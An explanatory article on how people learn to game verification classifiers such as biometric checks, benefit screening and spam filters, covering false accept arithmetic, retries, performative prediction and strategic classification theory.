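# How users learn to game verification classifiers, and how false accepts rise as a result

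## What a verification classifier decides and why its error rates move

A verification classifier is a rule or model that decides who or what gets through. It gives each case a numerical score and passes those at or above a threshold. Mail providers run them on incoming email, welfare agencies on benefit applications, banks on photographs of identity documents, websites on the faces of visitors who claim to be adults, and tax authorities on refund claims. They range from points formulas simple enough for a paper form to neural networks. In every case, the score stands in for a fact that the operator cannot easily observe, such as whether a household is poor, a passport is real, or a visitor is at least eighteen.

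Because the score is only a stand-in, the classifier sometimes passes a case it should refuse (a false accept) or refuses one it should pass (a false reject). Operators usually estimate both error rates before launch, using test cases whose correct outcomes they know. After launch, users learn which behaviour passes from their own attempts or from one another, and the estimates are no longer accurate.

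### The threshold and the two errors

ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for testing systems that recognise people by face, fingerprint or voice, defines the false accept rate as the proportion of transactions with false claims that the system wrongly accepts, and the false reject rate as the proportion with true claims that it wrongly rejects. A false accept rate of 5% therefore means that the system accepts 5% of the transactions it should reject, not that 5% of the transactions it accepts are from impostors.

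In a hypothetical programme with 100,000 applicants, 1,000 are ineligible. The classifier has a false accept rate of 5% and a false reject rate of 1%, so it accepts 50 ineligible people and rejects 990 eligible ones. The lower rate produces about twenty times as many errors because it applies to 99,000 people rather than 1,000. About one in 1,960 of the 98,060 accepted applicants is ineligible, while slightly more than half of the 1,940 rejected applicants are eligible.

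A 5% rate is a reasonable assumption. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for passwordless sign-in, has drafted certification rules for software that checks photographed identity documents. The draft, *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), would cap the false accept and false reject rates at 10% each, though it describes both figures as examples still under discussion.

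The operator can lower either rate by moving the threshold, but this raises the other. Suppose that the scores of eligible and ineligible applicants both follow bell curves of the same width. Raising the threshold until only 1% of ineligible applicants pass then increases the false reject rate from 1% to 5%. The programme lets in 10 ineligible people instead of 50 but turns away 4,950 eligible people instead of 990, so it refuses 99 more eligible applicants for every additional ineligible one it stops. ISO/IEC call this relationship the detection error trade-off. Lowering both rates requires a different classifier whose scores separate the two groups more clearly.

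A "false positive" can mean a thief let in or an honest customer blocked, depending on the field. In fraud detection, a positive is a case that the system flags, so a fraud that slips through is a false negative. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), a paper on bias in fraud models, counts it this way. In face recognition, a positive is a match, so an impostor who slips through is a false positive. The terms "false accept" and "false reject" avoid this ambiguity. Biometric engineers also use "false match" and "false non-match" for the outcome of a single comparison.

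### Retries

NIST, the US standards agency, observes in its 2025 guidelines on authentication that operators of biometric systems usually choose a threshold that keeps false matches rare, because an honest person who fails can repeat the measurement. So can a dishonest one. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is

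$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With a false accept rate $p$ of 5% per attempt, an ineligible applicant who tries five times has a 22.6% chance of being accepted. The programme now accepts 226 of its 1,000 ineligible applicants instead of 50, although the classifier's error rate on each attempt is the same as it was in the laboratory.

Eligible people get almost all the benefit of retries from the second try. It cuts false rejects from 990 to about 10 but roughly doubles false accepts, from 50 to 97 or 98. Tries three to five eliminate the remaining 10 or so false rejects but add nearly 130 false accepts. On these numbers, two tries is a good limit.

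The 22.6% figure assumes that attempts are independent, which is probably wrong in most real systems. An applicant with a worn passport fails for the same reason every time. A forger who submits the identical image five times may get the identical score each time, so the repeats don't improve the odds. Someone who changes something after every refusal, however, can do better than 22.6%. The figure is therefore a reference point between those cases, not an upper limit.

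A false accept rate means little without its unit, such as per attempt, per transaction or per person. The FIDO Alliance counts document errors per transaction, and in its tests with physical documents one transaction may include up to five attempts. If a system allowed five independent attempts per transaction, it would have to keep false accepts to about 2.1% per attempt to stay under 10% per transaction. The rate per person can be higher still, because one person may make several transactions. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) mention a device that allows five transactions before it falls back on a PIN or password.

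This arithmetic is why systems cap retries. NIST requires biometric systems to keep false matches to one in 10,000. After five consecutive failures, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further try, up to a total of 50 failures. If the system also has an adequate detector for fakes, these limits rise to ten and 100. If each try is independent, someone who uses all 100 has about a one in 100 chance of getting in.

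### Four causes of a rise in false accepts

False accepts rise when ineligible applicants make more attempts, and also when each attempt is more likely to pass. Suppose 1,000 ineligible applicants each try once, with a 5% chance of passing. If 30% of them learn a trick that passes 20% of the time, the average pass rate rises to 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%, and 95 people get in instead of 50.

Standard tests before launch don't measure this, by design. ISO/IEC exclude people who deliberately try to subvert the system from the scope of their performance tests. The FIDO Alliance certifies a false accept rate based on "zero-effort" impostors, who simply present their own face or finger, and says in its requirements that this rate gives no information about dedicated attacks. Those are tested separately, against a much looser limit. NIST allows one false match in 10,000 zero-effort attempts, but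 recommends only that fewer than 7% of presentation attacks succeed, meaning attempts with a photograph, mask or other fake in front of the sensor. These upper limits are 700-fold apart, though a good system may do much better than either. If a system performed exactly at both limits and one impostor in a hundred switched from zero effort to a presentation attack, the average false accept rate would rise about eightfold.

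False accepts can also rise because more ineligible people apply. If word spreads that the programme is easy to enter and 3,000 ineligible people apply instead of 1,000, false accepts rise from 50 to 150 even if the false accept rate stays at 5%. An operator who reports only rates would miss this increase.

Lastly, the classifier itself may have changed. Someone may lower the threshold after complaints from honest applicants, a supplier may ship a new version, or the operator may refit the model on recent data. In biometrics, the change can happen one person at a time. NIST permits systems to update a user's template, the stored reference for that person's face or finger, with samples from later sign-ins so that it stays current as the person changes. If such a change raised the programme's false accept rate from 5% to 8%, for example, 80 ineligible people would get in even though no applicant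 had done anything new.

| What changes | False accept rate per attempt | False accept rate per person | Ineligible people let in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% | 50 |
| 30% learn a trick that passes 20% of the time | 9.5% | 9.5% | 95 |
| Everyone ineligible makes five independent tries | 5% | 22.6% | 226 |
| 3,000 ineligible people apply | 5% | 5% | 150 |
| The classifier changes (supposed figure) | 8% | 8% | 80 |

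The effects of these causes multiply. With the trick, the five tries and the 3,000 ineligible applicants combined, 36% of those applicants, or 1,080 people, get through. The causes also call for different responses. A cap on attempts limits retries but does little about a trick that works the first time. An influx of ineligible applicants may require only more staff to handle refusals, with no change to the classifier.

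### Natural drift, induced drift and gaming

Drift is any change over time in the cases or the classifier that alters the error rates. Much of it is natural drift, which nobody intends. For example, faces age, and new phone cameras produce slightly different images of the same face. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of how deployed models alter their own data, gives population ageing as an example of a shift that no model caused.

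Induced drift is change that the classifier brings about by being in use. The research literature calls it performative drift, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes it as a loop of two steps: the operator fits a model, and the data shift once the model is deployed. Real systems nearly always have both kinds. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the mixture as

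$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t.$$

Here $\theta$ is the deployed model and $\mathcal{D}_t(\theta)$ is the population of cases it meets at time $t$. $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the part of that population that responds to the model, $P_t$ is the part that changes for outside reasons or stays the same, and $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of $P_t$. In the example of the ineligible applicants and the trick, $\alpha_t$ is 0.7. Seven in ten applicants do not respond to the classifier and pass at 5%, while three in ten do respond and pass at 20%. If new cameras raised the pass rate of the unresponsive group from 5% to 6%, the average would go from 9.5% to 10.2%. You can't tell from the 10.2% average alone how much of the rise came from the cameras and how much from the trick.

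In principle, an operator could distinguish induced drift from drift caused by ageing by replacing the model. Induced drift depends on the model, so its direction should change, whereas faces keep ageing whatever software is running. This test is hard to use in practice because replacing the model also changes the error rates directly.

Induced drift can occur without any cheating. In *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025) give the example of a struggling company that struggles more because a model assigns it higher borrowing costs. Gaming is a narrower case, in which users change what the classifier measures without changing the fact that the measurement is supposed to establish.

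Gaming differs from real improvement. A learner can pass a driving test by learning to drive well or just by memorising the examiner's usual route. *When Predictions Shape Reality* distinguishes covariate shift, in which people's features change but the relation between features and outcomes stays the same, from concept shift, in which the relation itself changes. Improvement looks like covariate shift, since the driver who scores better also drives better. Gaming is a form of concept shift because it weakens the relation, so a given score goes with worse driving than it used to.

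Applicants who become eligible and applicants who learn to look eligible can look the same to the operator. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 ineligible applicants become eligible, perhaps because their circumstances change, and then pass 99% of the time like other eligible applicants. The programme accepts 98,154 people, of whom 45 are false accepts. If those 100 instead only learn to look eligible, and also pass 99% of the time, the programme still accepts 98,154 people, but 144 of them are false accepts.

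### Changing the input and changing the training data

All the tricks so far change the classifier's input, not the classifier itself. NIST (2025) calls this evasion in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attacker modifies a case so that a model already in use misjudges it. In poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the examples from which the model learns. While evasion gets one case through, poisoning changes the classifier, so it can also cause false accepts or false rejects in the cases of people who had no part in the attack.

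Evasion is easier for applicants who can submit cases and see the verdicts, which NIST calls query access. A retry is one such query, so it gives the applicant information as well as another chance to pass. The assumption that attempts are independent can therefore fail, because what an applicant learns from one attempt can make the next more likely to succeed. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, the rules for services that establish who an applicant is, require operators to prevent unsuccessful applicants from working out which of the details they supplied were correct.

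The two routes can also combine without anyone planning it, when successful evasion one year becomes bad training data for the next. Suppose the programme refits its model every year on last year's accepted applicants, counting them all as eligible, and leaves out those it refused because nobody established whether they were eligible. Of the 300 people who used the trick, 60 got in, a negligible share of 98,000 files. But if few honest applicants have similar files, those 60 make up nearly all the new model's training examples of that kind, and all of them are labelled "eligible".

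Whether retraining helps therefore depends on whether the operator learns the truth about past cases. Makowski and colleagues simulated ten rounds of induced drift on credit data. A fixed model fell from 71.5% accuracy to 63.2%, while one retrained each round on the true labels held at 71.4%. In a second simulation, where only one group adapts, as spammers do in spam filtering, the fixed model was right about half the time in most rounds and the retrained one made no mistakes. These populations are artificial, and accuracy combines false accepts with false rejects, so the results do not isolate false accepts. Makowski and colleagues conclude that retraining would work if the operator had unrestricted access to the true labels. When they let retraining influence the drift, the drift also changed direction from round to round, which made it harder for their own alternative method to follow.

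### Why operators rarely see false accepts

Operators of verification classifiers seldom have the true labels, and the missing ones are mostly those that would reveal false accepts. Eligible people have every reason to complain when a programme refuses them, but ineligible people it accepts have every reason to keep quiet, and their files look like any other approved file. Statisticians call the general problem selective labels, meaning that the truth is recorded only for cases that an earlier decision selected for checking. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease, traces the medical version, known as verification bias, back to 1983. If doctors choose which patients get the definitive test partly by how ill they look, estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong. A programme that investigates only the applications its classifier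 flags can misjudge the classifier's accuracy for the same reason.

Fraud detection is an exception. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* points out that a fraud the system lets through eventually comes to light, whereas nobody ever finds out whether a blocked transaction was honest. The difference seems to be whether the false accept leaves a victim who will notice. A cardholder can see a fraudulent charge on her statement, but nobody gets a statement showing that a household drew a benefit it does not qualify for or that a fifteen-year-old got past an age check. NIST requires identity services to give people who think they are victims of fraud a way to report it, and to monitor whether their fraud checks still work, but victims' reports cover only the frauds that victims discover.

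The totals an operator sees are a poor substitute for a count of false accepts. When the trick raises false accepts from 50 to 95, refusals fall from 1,940 to 1,895, and two batches of applicants would typically differ by about that much by chance alone. When 3,000 ineligible people apply instead of 1,000, refusals nearly double, to 3,840. The classifier is catching more cheats, as an operator could easily conclude from so large an increase, but it is also letting in three times as many. Only an audit of accepted cases would count false accepts directly, and at the original rate a random sample of 1,000 accepted cases would contain half a false accept on average.

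## A model of users who respond to the classifier

Strategic classification is a branch of machine-learning theory that predicts which users will change the features a classifier measures, and by how much. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model. It opens with the example of a school that finds children do better when their parents own many books. If the school starts to admit pupils by the number of books at home, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

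The model is a game with two moves. First the operator publishes a rule. Then each user, who knows the rule, decides which features to present. A user with true features $x$ picks the features $x'$ that maximise

$$g\,f(x') - c(x, x').$$

Here $f(x')$ is 1 if the rule accepts $x'$ and 0 if it refuses, $g$ is the value of acceptance to the user, and $c(x,x')$ is the manipulation cost of changing features from $x$ to $x'$. Users who already pass do nothing. The others find the passing features with the lowest manipulation cost and switch to them if that cost is below $g$. The operator wants the rule that makes the fewest errors after everyone has responded, and judges errors by each user's original features. In this model, changing features never makes an ineligible user eligible, so every change is gaming.

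The cost in this model can be something other than money. Hardt and colleagues tested their rule on 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, half of them spam. They assumed that removing a web address from a spam message hurts the spammer, because the message earns less without it, and that adding words is easy. They set these costs by hand and calculated how spammers would respond, rather than observing real responses. Their rule made fewer errors than a standard classifier once the simulated spammers gamed even a little, and it kept this advantage when the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. A field experiment in Kenya later measured real manipulation costs.

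### Everyone within reach moves to the threshold

Suppose that the features boil down to a single score $s$, that the rule accepts scores of $t$ or more, and that each added point costs $k$. A user below the threshold needs $t-s$ points, so she moves if $k(t-s) < g$, or

$$t - s < g/k.$$

The ratio $r = g/k$ is her reach. If acceptance is worth \$1,000 and a point costs \$2,000, her reach is half a point. Everyone who starts between $t-r$ and $t$ moves exactly to $t$, because a higher score would cost more and earn nothing extra. People who start lower don't try, much as some fraudsters give up once an identity check has blocked them. A rule with threshold $t$ in effect accepts everyone who started above $t-r$.

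Real classifiers usually combine many features. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the result still holds if the score is a weighted sum and each feature has a constant cost per unit. Users then spend only on the feature that raises their score most per dollar. If changing one item on a form adds two points for \$100 and changing another adds three points for \$300, everyone who games the classifier changes the first.

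Hardt and colleagues reach a similar result for what they call separable costs. In the simplest version, the model assigns each set of features a number, and switching to a set with a higher number costs the difference. The operator's best rule is then a threshold on that number. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that this makes one direction of every switch free. Either a tenant can pass as a homeowner at no cost or a homeowner can pass as a tenant at no cost, but often neither switch is free. Some restriction on costs seems necessary, however. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

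### Error rates before and after users adapt

Suppose ineligible people's scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and eligible people's scores follow a bell curve with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. With the threshold at 1, halfway between the means, the false accept rate and the false reject rate are both 15.9%. If everyone can then raise their score by 0.5, the classifier in effect accepts anyone who started above 0.5. The false accept rate rises to 30.9%, and the false reject rate falls to 6.7%.

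An operator who expects this can raise the threshold to 1.5. Only people who started above 1 can reach the new threshold, so both error rates return to 15.9%. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, in general, raising the threshold by the users' reach restores the original error rate exactly.

This repair costs eligible people money. The 15.0% of them who score between 1 and 1.5 used to pass for free and must now game the classifier to be accepted. At \$2,000 a point, they spend about \$470 each on average. The operator's error rates don't include this spending. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a smaller example, in which the operator raises a cut-off from 50 to 52 and people at 50 and 51, whom the original rule correctly identified as qualified, must pay to raise their scores. Social burden is the term in the literature for the average cost to eligible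 people of being accepted.

The burden is heavier for people with high manipulation costs. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models groups that face different costs, and cites the industry that prepares American students for the SAT admissions test. If one group of eligible people can add only 0.1 to their scores instead of 0.5, a threshold of 1.5 rejects 27.4% of them, compared with 15.9% of other eligible people.

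The result is worse if only ineligible people adapt, perhaps because honest applicants don't realise that they need to. A threshold of 1.5 still keeps false accepts at 15.9%, but it now rejects 30.9% of eligible people. Gaming has cut the distance between the two groups from 2 points to 1.5, so no threshold can keep both error rates as low as before. If both groups are equally large and both errors equally bad, the best threshold is 1.25, which makes both error rates 22.7%.

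| Threshold | Who can add 0.5 | False accept rate | False reject rate | Eligible people who pay to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0% |
| 1 | Everyone | 30.9% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| 1.5 | Everyone | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| 1 | Only ineligible people | 30.9% | 15.9% | 0% |
| 1.25 | Only ineligible people | 22.7% | 22.7% | 0% |
| 1.5 | Only ineligible people | 15.9% | 30.9% | 0% |

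The right threshold thus depends on who adapts, which an operator usually can't see.

### Do real scores pile up at the threshold?

The model is easy to test. With a threshold of 1 and a reach of 0.5, it predicts that nobody will score between 0.5 and 1, and that about 12% of people will score exactly 1 if the two groups are equally large. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that some break of this kind must appear in the scores whenever perfectly informed users respond at all, and then look for it in earlier studies.

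Studies mostly don't find a jump in the number of scores just above a cut-off. American lenders commonly used a credit score of 620 as the cut-off for prime loans, but scores in a 2003 dataset show no jump there. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants a reason to buy a few fake reviews, yet one study found no significant jump at the rounding points. New York's high-school exit exams did show jumps at the pass marks, because teachers were raising scores that fell just short. The jumps disappeared after reforms in 2012 largely stopped this.

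The teachers knew the pass mark and controlled the score completely. Borrowers and restaurants had much less control, and the pupils evidently couldn't place their own scores just above the pass mark. Sharp bunching is therefore good evidence of gaming by someone who knows the threshold and controls the score, but a smooth distribution doesn't rule out gaming.

### Users who have to guess the rule

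Many operators keep their rules secret. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies this case, in which users must estimate the classifier from whatever data they can get. Their mistakes can help or hurt the operator. Suppose the true threshold is 1 but everyone believes it is 0.8. People who started between 0.3 and 0.8 move to 0.8 and fail, and false accepts stay at 15.9%. If everyone believes it is 1.2, people who started as low as 0.7 pass, false accepts rise to 24.2%, and some eligible people raise their scores more than they needed to.

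Secrecy works badly when the operator has already raised the threshold. If the threshold is 1.5 and everyone believes it is 1.2, nobody's effort to pass succeeds. False accepts drop to 6.7%, but the rule refuses 30.9% of eligible people, including those who made the effort to reach 1.2.

Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Secrecy may also favour fraudsters over honest users, since a fraudster who submits dozens of cases learns more about the threshold than an honest person who applies once. The operator is then in the lower half of the table, where only ineligible people adapt.

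Users can also misjudge a rule that is public. Models still usually start from a perfectly informed user, and even *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), a paper about more realistic behaviour, does so. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a modest change called noisy response, in which each user responds perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the rule. If users are as likely to place the threshold too low as too high, at least half of those within reach of it fall short. With a threshold of 1, false accepts then rise to at most 23.4%, compared with 30.9% when users are perfectly informed.

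The operator should therefore raise the threshold by less than it would under the standard model. At a threshold of 1.5, at least 23.4% of eligible people fail, rather than the 15.9% predicted by the standard model. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the best threshold under noisy response is lower than under the standard model, and that, among a broad class of models, the standard model's best rule imposes the largest social burden. Retries would weaken this protection.

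### Stable rules and optimal rules

To choose a threshold of 1.5 in advance, the operator must know how users will respond. Most operators instead retrain on recent data when performance slips. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a theory of what happens when they retrain repeatedly. The theory covers strategic classification as a special case but doesn't require a model of what users want. It assumes only that the population shifts smoothly as the rule changes, as the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains.

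Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ again be the population that responds to model $\theta$, and let $\ell(Z;\theta)$ be the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a case $Z$. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of good model:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

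A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the population that it produced, so retraining on that population returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the population that results after users respond to it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) still uses both definitions, and treats separately the case in which predictions change outcomes but not features, which is the reverse of gaming, where users change their features but not their outcomes.

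In the score example, suppose that there are as many ineligible people as eligible ones, that everyone can add 0.5 to their score, and that the operator starts with a threshold of 1 and learns the truth about every case. The people who raise their scores to exactly 1 include 15.0% of the ineligible group but only 9.2% of the eligible group, so retraining moves the threshold just past them, to 1.01. Users then raise their scores to 1.01, and the operator retrains again.

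This continues until the threshold reaches 1.25. The crowd there is half eligible and half ineligible, and retraining has converged because no refit on the current data does any better. The false accept rate is 22.7% and the false reject rate is 10.6%, whereas both would be 15.9% at the optimal threshold of 1.5. The stable threshold produces only about 5% more errors in total than the optimal one, but it lets in 43% more ineligible people, and retraining would not reveal the problem to the operator.

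This stable point can disappear if some users never adapt. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in the standard model any randomly chosen share of such users, however small, is enough to eliminate stable points. Suppose one user in ten never adapts. The threshold climbs as before, but this excludes the non-adapters who score between 1 and the threshold, most of whom are eligible. When the threshold reaches about 1.24, accepting them becomes worthwhile, so retraining lowers it back to 1. The gamers gather at 1 again, and the threshold starts to climb again. The operator would see error rates rise and fall even though the users' abilities and aims hadn't changed.

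### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down if the population responds mildly enough. They measure the response by a number $\varepsilon$. If the operator changes the model by one unit, the cases move by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, measured by the cheapest way of rearranging one population into the other. Two further numbers describe the loss. The first, $\beta$, limits how fast its slope can change when the model or the data change. The second, $\gamma$, is its minimum curvature, which determines how firmly the data pin down a single best model. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

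$$\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta.$$

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance to about a thousandth or less of its original size. If it is 0.9, as much as 35% may remain after ten rounds, and if it is 1 or more, the distance isn't guaranteed to shrink. The stable and optimal models are also close together when users respond mildly, because the distance between them is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes as a case changes.

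For each of these conditions that they drop, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which retraining fails. In their simplest example of a population that responds too abruptly, the outcome is 0 when the model predicts at least one half and 1 when it predicts less. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A trick that fraudsters use only while nobody is checking for it would produce the same kind of cycle. Once the operator starts checking, fraudsters stop using the trick. The check then looks useless in the new data, so retraining drops it, and fraudsters start using the trick again.

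The threshold example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either, because the number of errors jumps when the threshold crosses a person's score instead of curving smoothly. The guarantee suits models that output probabilities and are trained with a smooth loss. Noise in users' responses also helps, because it spreads people out around the threshold. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, with this noise, stable points still exist when only some users adapt.

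Perdomo and colleagues tested whether retraining settles on a credit dataset of 18,357 people, using a formula to simulate how borrowers would change three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the response was weak and never settled when it was strong. A gentler method, which adjusts the old model by one small step each round, also settled when the response was weak, although none of the strengths they tried met the theorem's condition for that method. A system that fails the condition may therefore still settle, but it isn't guaranteed to.

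A later review, also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes similar guarantees for several operators who retrain at once and for users who influence one another through a network. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction*, extend these guarantees to organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data. All these results require some limit on how strongly the population responds. Operators who can't count on that limit can penalise large changes between successive versions of the model, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes. This can stop the swings, but the model may still settle far from the optimum.

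### Who adapts faster

The standard model assumes that users respond instantly, but real users need time to learn. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) models both sides as learning over time, and finds that their relative speed determines which side is actually responding to the other.

If a spam filter stays in place for months while senders adapt every week, the senders fully adjust to each version, and the operator can compare versions by how they perform after the adjustment. Zrnic and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions this process leads to the optimal rule, which is 1.5 in the score example. If the operator instead retrains every few hours, the filter has already adapted to a new kind of message by the time senders see how well it worked. Senders then do best to choose messages that will work against the filter's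 next version, which means that the users move first and the operator follows. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-hailing drivers who sometimes moved first deliberately, logging off together until the pricing algorithm raised fares and then returning.

When users adapt faster than the operator, the result can be the outcome the operator prefers, because the operator moves first and can correctly anticipate their response. To gain this advantage, the operator has to try different rules and compare the results after users have adjusted. Updating slowly is not enough, since an operator that only refits to the latest data every few months is doing ordinary retraining and can get stuck at 1.25.

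Zrnic and colleagues also prove that when the operator uses logistic regression, a common method for estimating probabilities, and gaming doesn't alter the true outcomes, both sides prefer users to lead. In the score example, if an operator quickly cancels any general rise in scores, users as a group gain nothing from the effort of raising them. But this reasoning treats the users as a single player. An individual applicant would still gain by adding half a point if the others did not, so the result probably applies better to an organised group, such as the drivers, than to thousands of separate applicants.

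### Learning by copying others

Most people who game a classifier don't calculate a best response. They copy something that worked for someone else. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, model this with an equation from evolutionary biology,

$$\dot{y}_j = y_j\,(f_j - \bar{f}),$$

in which the share $y_j$ of users who follow strategy $j$ grows when its payoff $f_j$ is above the average payoff $\bar{f}$. Operators copy successful operators in the same way.

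Their example is lending. Ineligible borrowers can fake their applications at a cost of 1 or genuinely improve at a cost of 5, and a loan is worth 50 to them. Lenders choose between two rules. The moderate rule accepts every eligible borrower but also everyone who fakes. The strict rule catches the fakers but refuses eligible borrowers unless they too spend 5 to strengthen their applications. The lender earns 10 on a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one.

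When half the borrowers were eligible, every starting mixture that Couto and colleagues tried led to the same outcome. All lenders were strict, all eligible borrowers paid, and all ineligible borrowers faked without success. There were no false accepts, but the burden on eligible borrowers was the highest possible. When more than 83% of borrowers were eligible, a second outcome was also possible, in which lenders stayed moderate, eligible borrowers paid nothing, and every ineligible borrower faked and got a loan. Lenders tolerated this 100% false accept rate because so few loans were bad.

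Faster adaptation by lenders made this second ending more common. With 85% of borrowers eligible and good loans earning 20, 30% of starting mixtures led to it when both sides adapted at the same speed, and 52% did when lenders adapted five times as fast. The payoffs suggest that fast lenders abandon the strict rule before enough eligible borrowers have learned to pay to satisfy it. If all ineligible borrowers fake, the moderate rule earns more than the strict one until about 56% of eligible borrowers are paying.

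Couto and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't entirely agree with Zrnic and colleagues, and suggest that the difference may come from having many competing lenders. Their lenders also switch between two ready-made rules instead of refitting a model to data. The result is a reason to doubt that faster retraining always helps, but it is weak evidence about a single agency that retrains its own classifier.

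Better detection changed the outcome more than speed did. When the moderate rule detected every fake, 96% of starting mixtures ended in a state where lenders were moderate, eligible borrowers bore no burden, and ineligible borrowers improved instead of faking. Couto and colleagues concede that perfect detection is a strong assumption. They also tried having strict lenders tell refused applicants how to qualify. Most starting mixtures then led ineligible borrowers to improve, though eligible borrowers still bore a burden. Other mixtures produced a cycle in which faking rose as lenders relaxed their rules and fell as they tightened them.

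### Features that cause the outcome

The best threshold is different when users actually improve instead of gaming the classifier. Shrivastava and colleagues study users whose chance of being eligible rises with their score, following the same relationship between score and eligibility that held before anyone adapted. With a single score, the best threshold then lies between the original one and the fully raised one, or between 1 and 1.5 in the example. Someone who climbs from 0.9 to 1.2 is now as likely to be eligible as anyone else at 1.2, so the operator has less reason to reject her.

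Whether a change counts as improvement depends on which feature changes. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) distinguish features that cause the outcome from features that are only correlated with it. In their lending example, income helps a borrower repay, while education may predict repayment only because both reflect a family's social position. In that case, a borrower becomes more likely to repay by raising her income but not by getting a diploma to impress the bank.

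They prove that a rule which uses only causal features can classify everyone correctly after users adapt. Suppose a borrower repays if her income plus hidden help from her family comes to at least \$30,000, and the help is either nothing or \$5,000. Incomes between \$25,000 and \$30,000 are ambiguous, because repayment depends on help the bank can't see. If the bank demands \$30,000 and everyone in this range can and will earn the difference, they all qualify and repay. Anyone who remains below \$25,000 would default even with family help, so the bank is right to refuse them. The rule also keeps working if borrowers become willing to make a greater effort.

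The conditions are demanding. The hidden factor must affect the outcome only within a limited band, increasing the causal feature must never worsen the outcome, chance must play no part, and everyone in the band must be able to make the move. If people in the band could add only \$3,000, the bank would refuse those with family help and incomes just above \$25,000, who would have repaid. When chance does play a part, Góis and colleagues prove the weaker result that the loss of the best causal rule learned from old data stays below a fixed limit however much users adapt. There is no such limit for a rule that also uses accompanying features. However, a causal rule discards information that would have been useful if nobody had gamed it.

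Users may also benefit when an operator anticipates gaming, though they lose in the short run because fewer of them get accepted. A borrower who fakes her way into a mortgage and then defaults is worse off, and if that harm is large enough, users as a whole gain from a rule that pushes them to improve. Góis and colleagues tested these results on simulated data and on real feature data with simulated responses, so nobody has yet shown that they hold in a deployed system.

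Many verification classifiers have no causal features to use, only features that are effects of the fact being verified. A smooth face doesn't make a visitor fifteen, and a convincing photograph of a passport doesn't make the passport real. An ineligible person can therefore change these features only by gaming. Welfare is an intermediate case, because a household can become eligible by earning less. This changes the fact that the agency wants to establish, but in a way the agency is unlikely to want to encourage.

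## Email spam filters: senders who rewrite until the message passes

An email spam filter decides which messages reach the inbox. Its false accepts are spam messages that it delivers, and its false rejects are legitimate messages that it blocks or files as spam. Most filters score how suspicious a message looks, so here a high score means refusal. Spammers are well placed to game that score because editing a message takes almost no effort, they can send one successful version to millions of people, and they can open an account with the same provider to see which versions arrive.

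### How innocent words outweigh suspicious ones

Many filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a method that treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. The filter first counts how often each word occurs in known spam and in known legitimate mail. It then scores a new message with words $w_1,\dots,w_n$ by

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

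and blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. A word that is more common in spam raises the score, and a word that is more common in legitimate mail lowers it. The method is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another. A list of unrelated words at the bottom of a message therefore counts as much as the same words in a real letter.

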